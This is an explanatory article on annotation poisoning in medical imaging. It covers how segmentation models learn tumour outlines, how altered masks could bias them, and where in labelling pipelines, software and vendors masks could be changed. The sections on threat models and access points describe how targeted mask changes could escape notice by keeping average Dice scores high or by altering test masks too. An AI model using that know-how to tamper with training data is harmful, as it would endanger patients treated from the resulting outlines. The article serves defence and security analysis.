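# Poisoned annotations in medical imaging: how altered tumour outlines corrupt segmentation models, and how labelling can be secured

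## How a segmentation model learns tumour boundaries from annotated scans

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a particular organ or tumour. Clinicians used to do this entirely by hand, slice by slice, but software models now do a growing share of it. A model learns from example scans with outlines that a person either drew or corrected after another model drew them. Annotation poisoning means deliberately altering these outlines so that the trained model makes errors, such as outlining tumours as smaller than they are. The damage this can do depends on what the model learns from each outline and on how developers produce and check the outlines.

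Tumour outlines matter because clinicians use them to plan treatment and check whether it is working. In radiotherapy, planners direct the dose at the outlined tumour plus a margin and try to spare everything else. Surgeons use outlines to see how close a tumour lies to vessels and healthy tissue. Oncologists compare outlines from successive scans to judge whether a treatment is working. Torrejón, Hernández and Sánchez (2026) list much the same uses for brain tumours, as well as diagnosis, in *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*.

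### Scans, voxels and masks

A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional slices. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a similar stack from the response of hydrogen nuclei to magnetic fields and radio pulses. Radiologists usually take several kinds of MRI image of the same region because each shows different tissue more clearly.

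A scan produces a volume, a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each holding one brightness value. In the pancreatic CT scans used in *CECT-Mamba* (2025), a slice has 512 × 512 voxels and the median scan has 57 slices, which makes about 15 million voxels. The typical voxel is 0.74 mm wide and 5 mm tall, so shifting an outline by one voxel moves it less than a millimetre within a slice but half a centimetre from one slice to the next.

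A mask is a second grid, the same shape as the scan, that holds a label for every voxel. The simplest masks use 1 for tumour and 0 for background. Masks from BraTS, a long-running series of brain tumour competitions, use separate labels for dead tissue, swelling and actively enhancing tumour. A mask records the tumour's edge only as the place where the labels change. Most of a mask is background. In the BraTS 2024 data that Torrejón and colleagues analysed, about 99% of voxels had no tumour or treatment-related label.

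### How training turns masks into outlines

Most segmentation models are based on U-Net, a network design published in 2015. Its first half repeatedly shrinks the scan, so that each value draws on a larger area of the scan at each step. The second half restores the full resolution, using shortcut connections that carry fine detail across from the first. The network outputs a tumour probability for every voxel.

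Researchers still disagree about which design is best. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, compared 19 configurations on six datasets and found that U-Net variants performed best when set up with nnU-Net, a tool that configures the network for each dataset automatically. In the 2026 benchmark by Torrejón and colleagues, newer "state-space" networks beat a plain 3D U-Net. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted a general-purpose image model, which outperformed U-Nets on every dataset from outside the training source. This disagreement matters less here because all these models learn the tumour boundary from the masks.

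The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are mostly random when training starts. At each step, the network receives a piece of a scan and outputs the probability that each point in it is tumour. A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the mask as a single number, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this number. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

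A row of ten voxels, each 1 mm wide, is enough to show the arithmetic. The annotator has marked voxels 3 to 6 as tumour, and the half-trained model gives these probabilities:

| Voxel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (y) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

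Cross-entropy loss treats every voxel as a separate yes-or-no question:

Cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of voxels. Each voxel contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to its label in the mask. Voxel 5 contributes little (−ln 0.9 = 0.11). Voxel 7 contributes much more (−ln 0.3 = 1.20), because the model assigned a probability of only 0.3 to "background", its label in the mask. The average over the row is 0.40.

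Soft Dice loss looks at the tumour as a whole and measures how badly prediction and mask overlap:

Soft Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ(p·y) / (Σp + Σy)

In the example, this gives 1 − (2 × 3.0) / (4.8 + 4) = 0.32. The loss is "soft" because it uses probabilities directly, without first converting them to yes or no.

Developers usually add cross-entropy and soft Dice loss together because most of a scan is background. Suppose that tumour fills one voxel in a hundred and a model outputs a probability of 0.01 everywhere. The model has found nothing, yet its cross-entropy is only about 0.06. Its soft Dice loss is 0.99, almost the worst possible value. *nnU-Net* (2018) used the sum of both losses, Torrejón and colleagues trained all five of their networks on it, and *UnionCE* (2026) still includes it among the baselines for a new loss.

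If the mask is changed to mark voxels 4 to 8 while the scan and the probabilities stay the same, cross-entropy drops from 0.40 to 0.24 and soft Dice loss from 0.32 to 0.20, so the same output now counts as more accurate. The next training step also changes. Cross-entropy pushes each voxel's score down or up in proportion to p − y, so the score for voxel 7 goes down under the first mask (0.7 − 0 = 0.7) and up under the second (0.7 − 1 = −0.3). Neither loss formula includes a biopsy result or the true extent of the disease, so in ordinary training the model learns where a tumour ends only from the mask.

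Some methods add a second source of training data. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merlin Plus*, also trained their model on written radiology reports, which give the number, location and size of tumours. These details can expose a mask that is in the wrong organ or is far too large or too small, but they give little information about exactly where a tumour's edge lies.

After training, a threshold turns the probabilities into an outline. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the example marks voxels 4 to 8. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would drop voxel 8 and make the outlined tumour a millimetre shorter. Where a mask has several labels, the software instead picks the most probable one for each voxel.

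### Scoring an outline

Developers score the finished outline by comparing it with a mask that was not used in training. Suppose the row above is such a test case, with the original mask of voxels 3 to 6. The model correctly marked voxels 4, 5 and 6 as tumour, so these are true positives (TP). Voxels 7 and 8 are false positives (FP), and voxel 3, which the model missed, is a false negative (FN).

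| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Dice score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Precision falls when the model marks healthy tissue as tumour, and recall falls when it misses tumour. The Dice score, usually the main result reported in the field, is twice the overlap of the two masks divided by the sum of their sizes. IoU gives the same information but is lower when the masks only partly overlap, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Papers sometimes confuse these metrics. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, describe a well-known cell-imaging competition that published the IoU formula under the name "precision", a mistake that influential later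 papers copied.

None of these four measures is in millimetres. Signed surface distance is. For a point x on the model's boundary, let d(x) be the distance to the nearest point on the mask's boundary:

s(x) = +d(x) if x lies outside the mask, −d(x) if x lies inside it

In the example, the mask runs from 2 mm to 6 mm and the prediction from 3 mm to 8 mm. The prediction's left edge is 1 mm too far in (−1) and its right edge is 2 mm too far out (+2), so the mean error is +0.5 mm. Ignoring the signs, the mean error is 1.5 mm. The sign shows whether a model draws tumours too large or too small, which a Dice score does not show.

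Published results often include two related unsigned measures. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two boundaries, 2 mm here. Papers often report the 95th percentile of the gaps (HD95) instead, so that a few stray voxels do not determine the result. The normalised surface distance, or surface Dice, is the share of both boundaries that lies within a set tolerance of the other. With a tolerance of 1 mm, it is one half in the example. Both measures depend on the software used. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025), in *MeshMetrics*, report that common open-source tools can differ by more than 100 mm on the Hausdorff distance for the same pair of masks, partly because they extract the boundary from the voxel grid in different ways.

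What counts as a good Dice score depends on the target. With the original nnU-Net, Isensee and colleagues got scores of about 0.91 on brain tumours. In *LiMT*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the best model on their liver dataset scored 0.97 for the liver but only 0.59 for its tumours. Disagreement between human readers partly limits how well a model can score. For the tumour types in *Merlin Plus*, two radiologists' masks had an average Dice score of just 0.53 when compared with each other.

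### From hospital archive to training set

*AMPLIFAI* (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a liver cancer dataset of 590 CT studies was made, so a scan from that dataset is a good example to follow.

Hospitals keep scans as DICOM files, whose headers hold the patient's name and date of birth alongside the technical settings. The personal fields have to be removed before a scan leaves the hospital. Liu and colleagues overwrote them for *LiMT*. Kulkarni and colleagues started from four public collections that were already anonymous and converted the files to NIfTI, a simpler research format. A few scans had lost their orientation data during anonymisation or conversion, and the team had to realign them by hand or discard them.

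The next step is pre-annotation, in which a model produces a first mask for a person to accept or correct. The *AMPLIFAI* radiologists outlined the first five cases by hand. The team trained an nnU-Net on those five and used its output as the starting point for further cases, then trained a fresh model after 20, 100 and 200 cases. Radiologists working late in the project were therefore correcting the output of a model trained on their colleagues' earlier masks. An error in an early mask can therefore reappear in the starting outlines of later cases, though the radiologists could still remove it.

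A resident and a senior radiologist then corrected each case independently. A validator who had annotated neither version picked one, took their union or intersection, or sent the case back with comments. Other projects review differently. In the BraTS data described in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025), one of two senior neuroradiologists either approved each mask or returned it. For the breast MRI training data of *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), two clinicians graded the automatic masks from "good" to "missed" and experts made corrections, but nobody approved the corrected masks. *BenchX* (2026) used human review for every case where two automatic systems disagreed, and added audits of common failures.

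The *AMPLIFAI* radiologists did all this while logged in remotely to a secure research environment at the hospital. The finished files, about 146 GB, then went to Hugging Face, a public hosting service, where anyone who enters the competition can download them.

Pre-annotation is now the normal way to build a large dataset. *Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift from drawing masks to refining automatic ones, because drawing by hand takes so long. For one large collection, it would take a radiologist over 12,000 hours, even at an optimistic ten minutes per mask. Bassi and colleagues timed both methods on 20 scans. Small tumours took 3 minutes with a pre-annotation and 16 without, while larger ones took 18 minutes with and 52 without. Four radiologists used pre-annotation to produce all 1,153 tumour masks in *Merlin Plus* in five months.

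Model assistance does not save every annotator time. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026), it cut a medical student's time per lung nodule from 25 to 18 seconds but made a senior radiologist very slightly slower. Correcting a model's masks can also mean anything from a glance to a full redraw. For the model that produced the first masks for *LiMT*, agreement with the clinicians was about 90% on the liver and below 10% on the tumours, so the radiologists must have drawn most of the tumour boundaries themselves.

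Annotators still draw some tumour outlines by hand. In *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026), glioma annotators could either draw everything or refine a model's output, so the exact share of hand-drawn masks is hard to give. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) reports that, for the 2025 BraTS reference standard, experienced neuroradiologists annotated the images twice from scratch and then twice more by refining nnU-Net output, with a week between rounds. That procedure was designed for a carefully studied benchmark. In datasets of thousands of scans, the typical training mask is now a model's output that a clinician has reviewed and changed where it seemed wrong.

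### Where the test masks come from

Before training, developers set some cases aside for validation. Kulkarni and colleagues used 531 cases for training and 59 for validation, and made sure no patient appeared in both groups. Near-duplicate images can still leak between groups, and Kutlusan and Li had to remove 114 of them from a breast ultrasound collection of 647 images.

Developers commonly use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the annotated cases into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. Torrejón and colleagues used it because the masks of the official BraTS validation cases are not public. They also held back a tenth of each training portion and kept the saved version of the model with the best Dice score on it. They therefore used masks from a single source to train the model, choose which version to keep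 and test it.

Hidden test sets do not necessarily break this link. The private *AMPLIFAI* test set went through the same annotation procedures as the public data, and in *FeTS++* the participating hospitals prepare their secret test cases under the same annotation protocol. This is reasonable, because a model tested under different drawing rules would lose marks for following the rules it had learned. But it means that a high score shows only agreement with the pipeline's masks. If every mask in a pipeline put the edge 2 mm too far out, a model that reproduced the error would score well. Kutlusan and Li make a related complaint that most published results in the field rest on held-out data from the training source, "which is not the deployment setting".

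Some test masks come from a different source than the training masks. *Effect of User-Prompted Priors on Semi-Automated Cancer Lesion Segmentation* (2026) based some of its training masks on PET, a scan of metabolic activity, and radiologists then adjusted them to fit the CT images. Its test set was a different CT collection, in which two experienced radiologists had outlined every lesion by hand.

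## What counts as annotation poisoning, and who could carry it out

In annotation poisoning, someone deliberately changes a project's masks so that the model trained on them gives wrong outputs, and the error reaches patients through that training. Anyone who can change the masks can change what the model learns. If the test masks come from the same source, that person can also change the standard developers use to judge the model.

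Annotation poisoning differs from tampering with a medical record because it does harm through the model trained on the altered data. If someone alters the outline in a patient's radiotherapy plan, only that patient is harmed. An altered training mask may not harm the person in the scan, whose treatment may have finished years earlier, but it affects later patients whose own scans nobody has touched.

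### How it differs from other attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Annotation poisoning is data poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels, which in segmentation are the masks.

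| What the attacker changes | Stage | NIST's term | Annotation poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training masks | Training | Data poisoning with control of labels | Yes |
| Training scans, but not their masks | Training | Clean-label data poisoning | No |
| The model's weights | Training or supply of the model | Model poisoning | No |
| A patient's scan | Use | Evasion | No |

Cleaning the training data would not help against an evasion attack, which can fool even a model trained on perfect masks. After annotation poisoning, the model gives wrong outlines on genuine scans, and developers have to find the false masks and retrain it.

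Much of the research on poisoning aimed at chosen cases assumes that the attacker cannot change labels. NIST explains that the attack would otherwise be simple, since an attacker who controls the labels can add examples with the wrong answer and the model will learn it. The harder version, called clean-label poisoning, suits fields such as malware detection, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus software labels them. Medical imaging is closer to the reverse, because the scans come from hospital machines while the masks may come from a contractor.

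A mask also gives an attacker finer control than a single label for the whole scan, which can only be switched between "tumour" and "no tumour". A mask labels millions of voxels, so an attacker can keep a real tumour in the right place but shift its outline by several millimetres.

### Lowering overall accuracy or aiming at chosen cases

NIST also separates attacks by goal. An availability attack makes a model so unreliable that people cannot use it. An integrity attack leaves the model in service but makes it give the outputs the attacker wants. Poisoning attacks of this second kind usually affect a few chosen cases, a whole subgroup of cases, or any image that carries a hidden signal. (NIST's third goal, breaching privacy, has little to do with false outlines.)

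Availability attacks are usually easy to notice because the standard accuracy measures fall sharply. They can also take a lot of work, since NIST notes that an attacker who simply mislabels examples may have to alter a large share of the training set. Attacks on a subgroup need far fewer examples, in proportion to the subgroup's size, and barely change the average score. Suppose a model has a Dice score of 0.80 on all tumours, and poisoning cuts it to 0.50 for a subgroup that makes up 5% of test cases. The overall score becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.785. A developer could easily attribute this drop of 0.015 to chance. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that there are limits to how well any defence can protect subgroups.

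Segmentation complicates this division. An attacker who enlarged every mask in a project, including the test masks, could affect every patient without lowering the Dice score. This resembles an availability attack because it affects every patient, but its goal makes it an integrity attack, since the model remains in use and produces the outlines the attacker wants. Accuracy measures can reliably reveal poisoning only if the attacker could not alter the test masks.

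### Hard cases

Suppose a vendor pays a contractor per mask, and he accepts every pre-annotation without looking at it. Outside medicine, contractors who help train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for similarly using AI to do the work, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). The mask contractor is cheating his employer, but this is not poisoning, because he is not trying to make the model draw tumours wrongly. It can still do as much damage, since if the pre-annotation model tends to draw tumours too small, the masks he accepts will train the next model to do the same.

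A clinician who always draws generous outlines is also outside the definition if she intends them to be right. She may want to include disease at an edge that the scan shows poorly. If the project's rules call for a tighter outline, her masks contain a consistent error, one that moves boundaries the same way in case after case. If she drew the same masks to make a product overstate tumour growth and increase sales of a treatment, that would be poisoning. Since the two sets of files could be identical, a wrong outline is not enough to prove poisoning. Proof also requires evidence of who changed the outline and why.

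Hacking a pre-annotation model falls within the definition even if every annotator is honest, because somebody meant the masks to be false, whether or not that person approved them. In NIST's terms, the attacker first poisons one model, whose outlines then poison the training data of the next. However, only the errors that annotators fail to correct reach that training data, and in *LiMT* the radiologists evidently redrew most of the tumour boundaries.

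In the last case, *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a U-Net when synthetic scans make up part of its training data. They took MRI scans of 150 glioma patients, with their tumour masks, from BraTS 2021. They made another 150 synthetic MRI scans using an image-generating model trained on 660 pairs of CT and MRI scans. They mixed the real and synthetic scans in different proportions, trained a U-Net on each mixture and tested each U-Net on real scans.

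| Synthetic share of training scans | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Recall | 0.914 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.929 | 0.833 | 0.758 |

This experiment is not annotation poisoning, because it had no attacker and Li and colleagues changed the images, not the outlines. It is better described as a study of poor-quality training data. The Dice score dipped when 17% of the training scans were synthetic, recovered fully at 33% and fell clearly only when most were synthetic. Results also varied more from scan to scan at the highest synthetic shares, with a standard deviation of 0.27 at 83%, compared with 0.12 with real scans alone.

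Having fewer real scans may explain part of the fall. With only 150 synthetic scans available, a training set that was 83% synthetic could contain at most 30 real ones. The comparison includes no model trained on 30 real scans alone, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the synthetic images and how much from having fewer real ones.

The study does show a problem with one common measure, the share of voxels labelled correctly. It barely fell, from 0.998 with no synthetic scans to 0.997 with 83% synthetic scans, because nearly all of a brain scan is background. A developer who watched only that number would have missed the decline.

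### Who might do it

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat insiders as the main threat. These include radiology technicians, pathology staff, clinical data analysts and research coordinators, who all handle training data as part of their jobs. They assume that the attacker can alter data within those duties but has no access to the model's code or the training servers. Annotators fit this description well, since their job involves changing masks.

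Proposed motives for poisoning include harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging an institution, weakening a competitor, ideology and personal gain. For attacks through suppliers, the possible attackers also include governments, rival vendors and rogue employees. An annotator with a grievance might alter tumour outlines, as might a company that wants a rival's product to fail a trial. These motives are guesses, since there is no known attacker to study.

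### Where someone could change a mask

A mask passes through several people and systems after it is first drawn and before it is used for training. At each stage, different people are best placed to notice a change.

| Point of access | What an attacker could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's account | Masks assigned to that person | A second reader, if the project uses one |
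| Annotation vendor | Any mask the vendor delivers, and perhaps its quality records | The client, by checking cases independently |
| Annotation software | Masks and drawing instructions within reach of the stolen permissions | Annotators who reopen a case, and administrators who read the logs |
| Storage | Finished masks, after clinicians have approved them | Data managers who compare files with the approved versions |
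| Public dataset | The copy that other developers download | The publisher, or users who have an earlier copy |
| Hospital in a shared training scheme | Its own masks | Its own staff, since the other hospitals never see them |

What one annotator could do depends heavily on the review procedure. A false mask would have needed a senior neuroradiologist's approval to enter the BraTS data, whereas corrected masks in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* did not need anyone's approval. A second reader cannot protect against a mask being changed in storage after review, because the clinical work on that case is over.

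A single change to a public dataset can affect many models. NIST warns that an attacker with little money could control part of the public data used to train models, though the research behind this warning concerns large collections gathered from the internet. A curated imaging dataset with one official copy is a harder target, but the risk rises when developers use copies that others have converted or re-uploaded.

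In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own scans and masks, and sends only changes to the model's weights to a central server. A hospital that falsifies its masks is committing annotation poisoning, while one that tampers with the weight changes directly is committing model poisoning. In both cases the coordinator receives only the weight changes, and neither it nor the other hospitals can see the masks.

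Abtahi and colleagues give an example with 50 institutions, one of which contributes 250 poisoned samples among 20,000. If all 50 contribute equally, the poisoned samples make up 1.25% of that institution's data but only 0.025% of the combined data. The institution's staff would therefore have a much better chance of finding the problem than anyone looking at the combined model.

### Flaws in annotation and imaging software

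Attackers can exploit flaws in annotation software. In CVAT, an open-source tool for annotating images and video, users attach a guide to each task to explain how to do it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44369* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, someone who could edit a guide could plant code in it. The code ran in the browser of anyone who opened the guide, with that person's account permissions. If a project manager opened it, the attacker would gain the manager's permissions. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10, and version 2.64.0 fixes it.

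An earlier CVAT flaw, which took even less to exploit, let users with staff status make themselves administrators with full access to the data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-23526* (2026). Version 2.55.0 fixed it.

The risk to pre-annotation models is clearer in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging. Developers often download a partly trained model to save time and money. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) warns that loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a data-processing function; no fix was known when the advisory came out. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) gives a medium rating to a third flaw, in how MONAI unpacked certain downloads.

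A flaw in Label Studio, another annotation tool, could let an attacker read files elsewhere on the server, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-25295* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. That could leak patient data, but reading the files would not alter the masks. All these advisories describe what a flaw would allow, and none is evidence that anyone has used one to poison a medical model.

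### The Mercor breach

Hackers have broken into at least one large supplier of training data. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to law to produce data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. They had planted code in the library that collected login credentials from companies using it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

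The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Meta paused its work with the company amid concern that the stolen material revealed how leading AI models are trained, according to The Next Web (2026).

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, told the company's experts that it had finished investigating. According to the security news site teiss, Mercor said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Nolan's article and the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, both describe stolen or exposed data, but neither mentions altered labels.

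The breach is good evidence that annotation vendors get hacked, and that attackers can get in through software the vendors did not write, but it is not a case of poisoning. A stolen login would let someone change labels only if the account had permission to do so. The named customers are also general AI companies rather than makers of tumour-outlining software.

### What the health-care evidence supports

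Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and built eight attack scenarios of their own, which deserve different weight from the studies.

The studies report experiments under laboratory conditions. For convolutional networks, the family that includes U-Net, Abtahi and colleagues report 100 to 500 poisoned samples and success rates of 70% to 95%. The success rate is the share of inputs containing a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker, that produced the false output. Most of the image experiments used standard collections of everyday pictures, but some used medical datasets. The summary of attack results does not include segmentation.

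They also conclude that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training set, so a bigger dataset would offer little protection. A main source for this is a 2025 study of language models, and the conclusion may not apply to moved tumour edges. When an attack uses a trigger, only the poisoned examples contain it, so no honest example contradicts them, but a falsely drawn tumour conflicts with every honest mask of a similar tumour.

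The eight scenarios apply these results to imagined hospitals. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia detector then misses cases in certain groups of patients. In another, one compromised institution out of 20 to 50 corrupts a shared pathology model, which then misclassifies rare cancers. None of the eight involves tumour outlines. Abtahi and colleagues call them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three, and reserve a high rating for scenarios directly supported by studies relevant to health care.

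The same caution applies to their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. The estimate comes from expert judgement, not from timing real attacks, although it appears in the abstract next to the experimental results.

A brief search of news coverage in late 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning medical annotations. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company that found altered masks might not announce it, and one that never compared its masks with independent outlines might not notice the changes.

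### How worried to be

Sceptics first question the motive, because poisoning tumour outlines offers no quick payment. Most of the real attacks on machine learning that NIST describes involve fooling a finished model for money. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes, by people trying to claim unemployment benefits. Other attackers got fake web pages past a phishing detector by methods as simple as cropping or blurring an image. A criminal who has broken into a hospital or vendor can steal data and demand a ransom, which is roughly what Lapsus$ tried with Mercor.

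This is a good reason to expect few attacks by ordinary criminals. It applies less to insiders, who already have access and may care more about revenge or a competitor's failure than about quick money. They also don't need the technical skill to break in. Still, the concern about insiders is based on opportunity, since there is no record of anyone doing it.

The sceptic can also say that clinicians check a model's outlines before treating anyone. That check should catch a tumour drawn in the wrong organ, or a plainly visible one that the model missed. Smaller errors are harder to judge because honest experts often disagree, as the *Merlin Plus* radiologists did. A clinician who would have drawn the edge somewhat differently therefore has little reason to suspect an attack. The protection this check gives depends on how far the boundary has moved, and on whether an error small enough to pass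 would change the treatment.

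## How far a boundary must move before it matters

Moving a tumour's outline by a millimetre or two can greatly change the volume it encloses, because much of a round object's volume lies near its surface. If the outline of a spherical tumour 30 mm across moves inward by 1 mm all the way round, the radius falls from 15 mm to 14 mm. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the new mask contains (14/15)³, or 81%, of the original volume, and the other 19% is labelled as background.

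The Dice score follows from the same figure. The smaller mask lies wholly inside the larger one, so the overlap is simply the smaller mask. If q is the share of the volume that remains:

Dice = 2q / (1 + q)

For the 1 mm shift this gives 0.90. Other sizes give very different results:

| Tumour diameter | Inward shift | Volume lost | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 1 mm | 49% | 0.68 |
| 10 mm | 2 mm | 78% | 0.36 |
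| 30 mm | 1 mm | 19% | 0.90 |
| 30 mm | 2 mm | 35% | 0.79 |
| 60 mm | 1 mm | 10% | 0.95 |
| 60 mm | 2 mm | 19% | 0.90 |

The effect depends only on the ratio of the shift to the tumour's radius, so a 2 mm shift on the 60 mm tumour has the same effect as a 1 mm shift on the 30 mm tumour. Outward shifts change the volume more than inward shifts of the same size, but lower the Dice score slightly less. Enlarging the 30 mm tumour by 2 mm on every side adds 46% to its volume and gives a Dice score of 0.81.

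A single Dice threshold is therefore stricter for small tumours than for large ones. A developer who required a Dice score of at least 0.80 would accept a 3.8 mm inward shift on a 60 mm tumour but reject a 0.7 mm inward shift on a 10 mm tumour. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* reports the same pattern in healthy organs, where minor boundary errors disproportionately lowered the scores of small structures.

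### What an average Dice score can hide

The Dice score does not measure the direction of an error. An outline of the 30 mm tumour scores about 0.90 whether it is 1 mm too small all round, 1 mm too large all round, or the right size but 2 mm off to one side. Only the outline that is too large contains the whole tumour.

Averaging Dice scores over many patients makes it even harder to tell whether a model's errors all go in the same direction. Suppose that, in a group of 30 mm tumours, model A places the boundary 1 mm too far in for half of them and 1 mm too far out for the rest, while model B places it 1 mm too far in for all of them. Both models have an average Dice score of 0.90. Model A has a mean signed surface distance of zero and an almost correct average volume, whereas model B has a mean signed surface distance of −1 mm and misses 19% of each tumour's volume.

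The score also does not depend on what lies next to the error. An abstract republished by Physician's Weekly compares segmentation metrics with changes in radiation dose to healthy organs in brain tumour patients. For the highest doses, the correlation between the score and the dose change was only −0.13, and 22 other metrics did about as badly. The direction an organ's outline had moved relative to the tumour was a much better guide to the dose change.

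The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) notes that none of these metrics has an agreed pass mark. It advises hospitals to calculate the effect on dose and have clinicians look at the outlines as well. Scores for a whole organ are unlikely to reveal a rare error in one part of a large organ, even one that matters clinically.

### From outline to radiation dose

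*In Silico Modelling of Tumour Margin Diffusion and Infiltration* defines the three nested volumes that radiotherapy planners use to set the region they treat. The gross tumour volume is the tumour visible on the scan. The clinical target volume adds tissue where cancer may have spread without showing on the scan. The planning target volume adds a margin for movement, such as breathing, and for small daily differences in the patient's position. Planners calculate the dose for this outermost volume.

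Suppose a planner adds 5 mm around the 30 mm tumour for suspected spread and another 5 mm for movement, making the treated region 50 mm across. If the tumour outline is 2 mm too small on every side, both margins move inward and the region shrinks to 46 mm. The visible tumour is still well inside, but only 3 mm is left for movement around the suspected spread, instead of 5 mm. If the patient lies 4 mm out of position, some of the suspected spread falls outside the treated region, whereas the correct outline would have kept it inside.

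*Tumor delineation* explains that an error in the tumour outline has a large effect on the tumour's dose because it stays the same throughout a course of treatment. Errors in patient positioning vary from day to day, so they partly average out.

Margins have also become smaller. Scanning patients before each session lets clinicians position them more accurately and use a thinner margin, which spares healthy tissue. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that hospitals can therefore no longer rely on large margins to compensate for outline errors. The risk is greatest where the dose falls steeply at the edge of the target, as in stereotactic radiotherapy, which gives very high doses in a few sessions and needs millimetre accuracy. An error where the dose changes little is less likely to matter.

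*Five-Year Sustained Complete Remission With Minimal Adverse Effects Following Radiosurgery* shows how steeply the measured dose can fall when an outline is expanded, in one patient with a 2 cm brain tumour that had spread from the lung. Inside the original outline, 98% of the volume received at least 19.4 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). This figure fell to 17.3 Gy when the outline was expanded by 1 mm, and to 15.4 Gy, about a fifth below the original, when it was expanded by 2 mm. By the same measure, a corrected outline of the tumour received 18.0 Gy. The patient was still in complete remission five years later, so a lower dose at the edge does not always lead to relapse.

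An outline that is too large exposes extra tissue to the full dose. In the 30 mm example, adding 2 mm to the outline on every side widens the treated region to 54 mm and increases the volume that receives the full dose by 26%. If the bowel or an optic nerve is nearby, the planner may have to choose between exceeding that organ's dose limit and giving the tumour a lower dose.

Some false outlines are islands, separate from the tumour. In *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022) added small false targets to the outline of one patient's glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in 61 simulated scenarios. The dose to the real target changed little. In the tests of island location, the dose covering 98% of the real target differed by at most 4.1%. But the islands increased the dose to healthy brain, generally by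 more when they were larger or further from the tumour.

The same team then trained models on 80 patients' masks, with no attacker, and found 1,887 false islands in 120 predicted outlines. Most of these disappeared when the team combined the outlines and added the safety margin, but 137 remained. They averaged about 1 cm³ and lay 38.5 mm from the real target.

### Effects on tumour dose and survival

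*Primary tumor volume delineation in head and neck cancer* compares a smaller and a larger outline for each of 14 cases. The visible tumour's volume differed by a median of 9%. If the smaller outline lay wholly inside the larger one, that difference would give a Dice score of about 0.95, which most developers would consider very good. Every plan based on the smaller outline met its dose goals for that outline, but in 8 of the 14 cases the rim between the two target outlines received too little radiation. In the worst case, the dose that reached 98% of the rim was only 67% of the planned dose.

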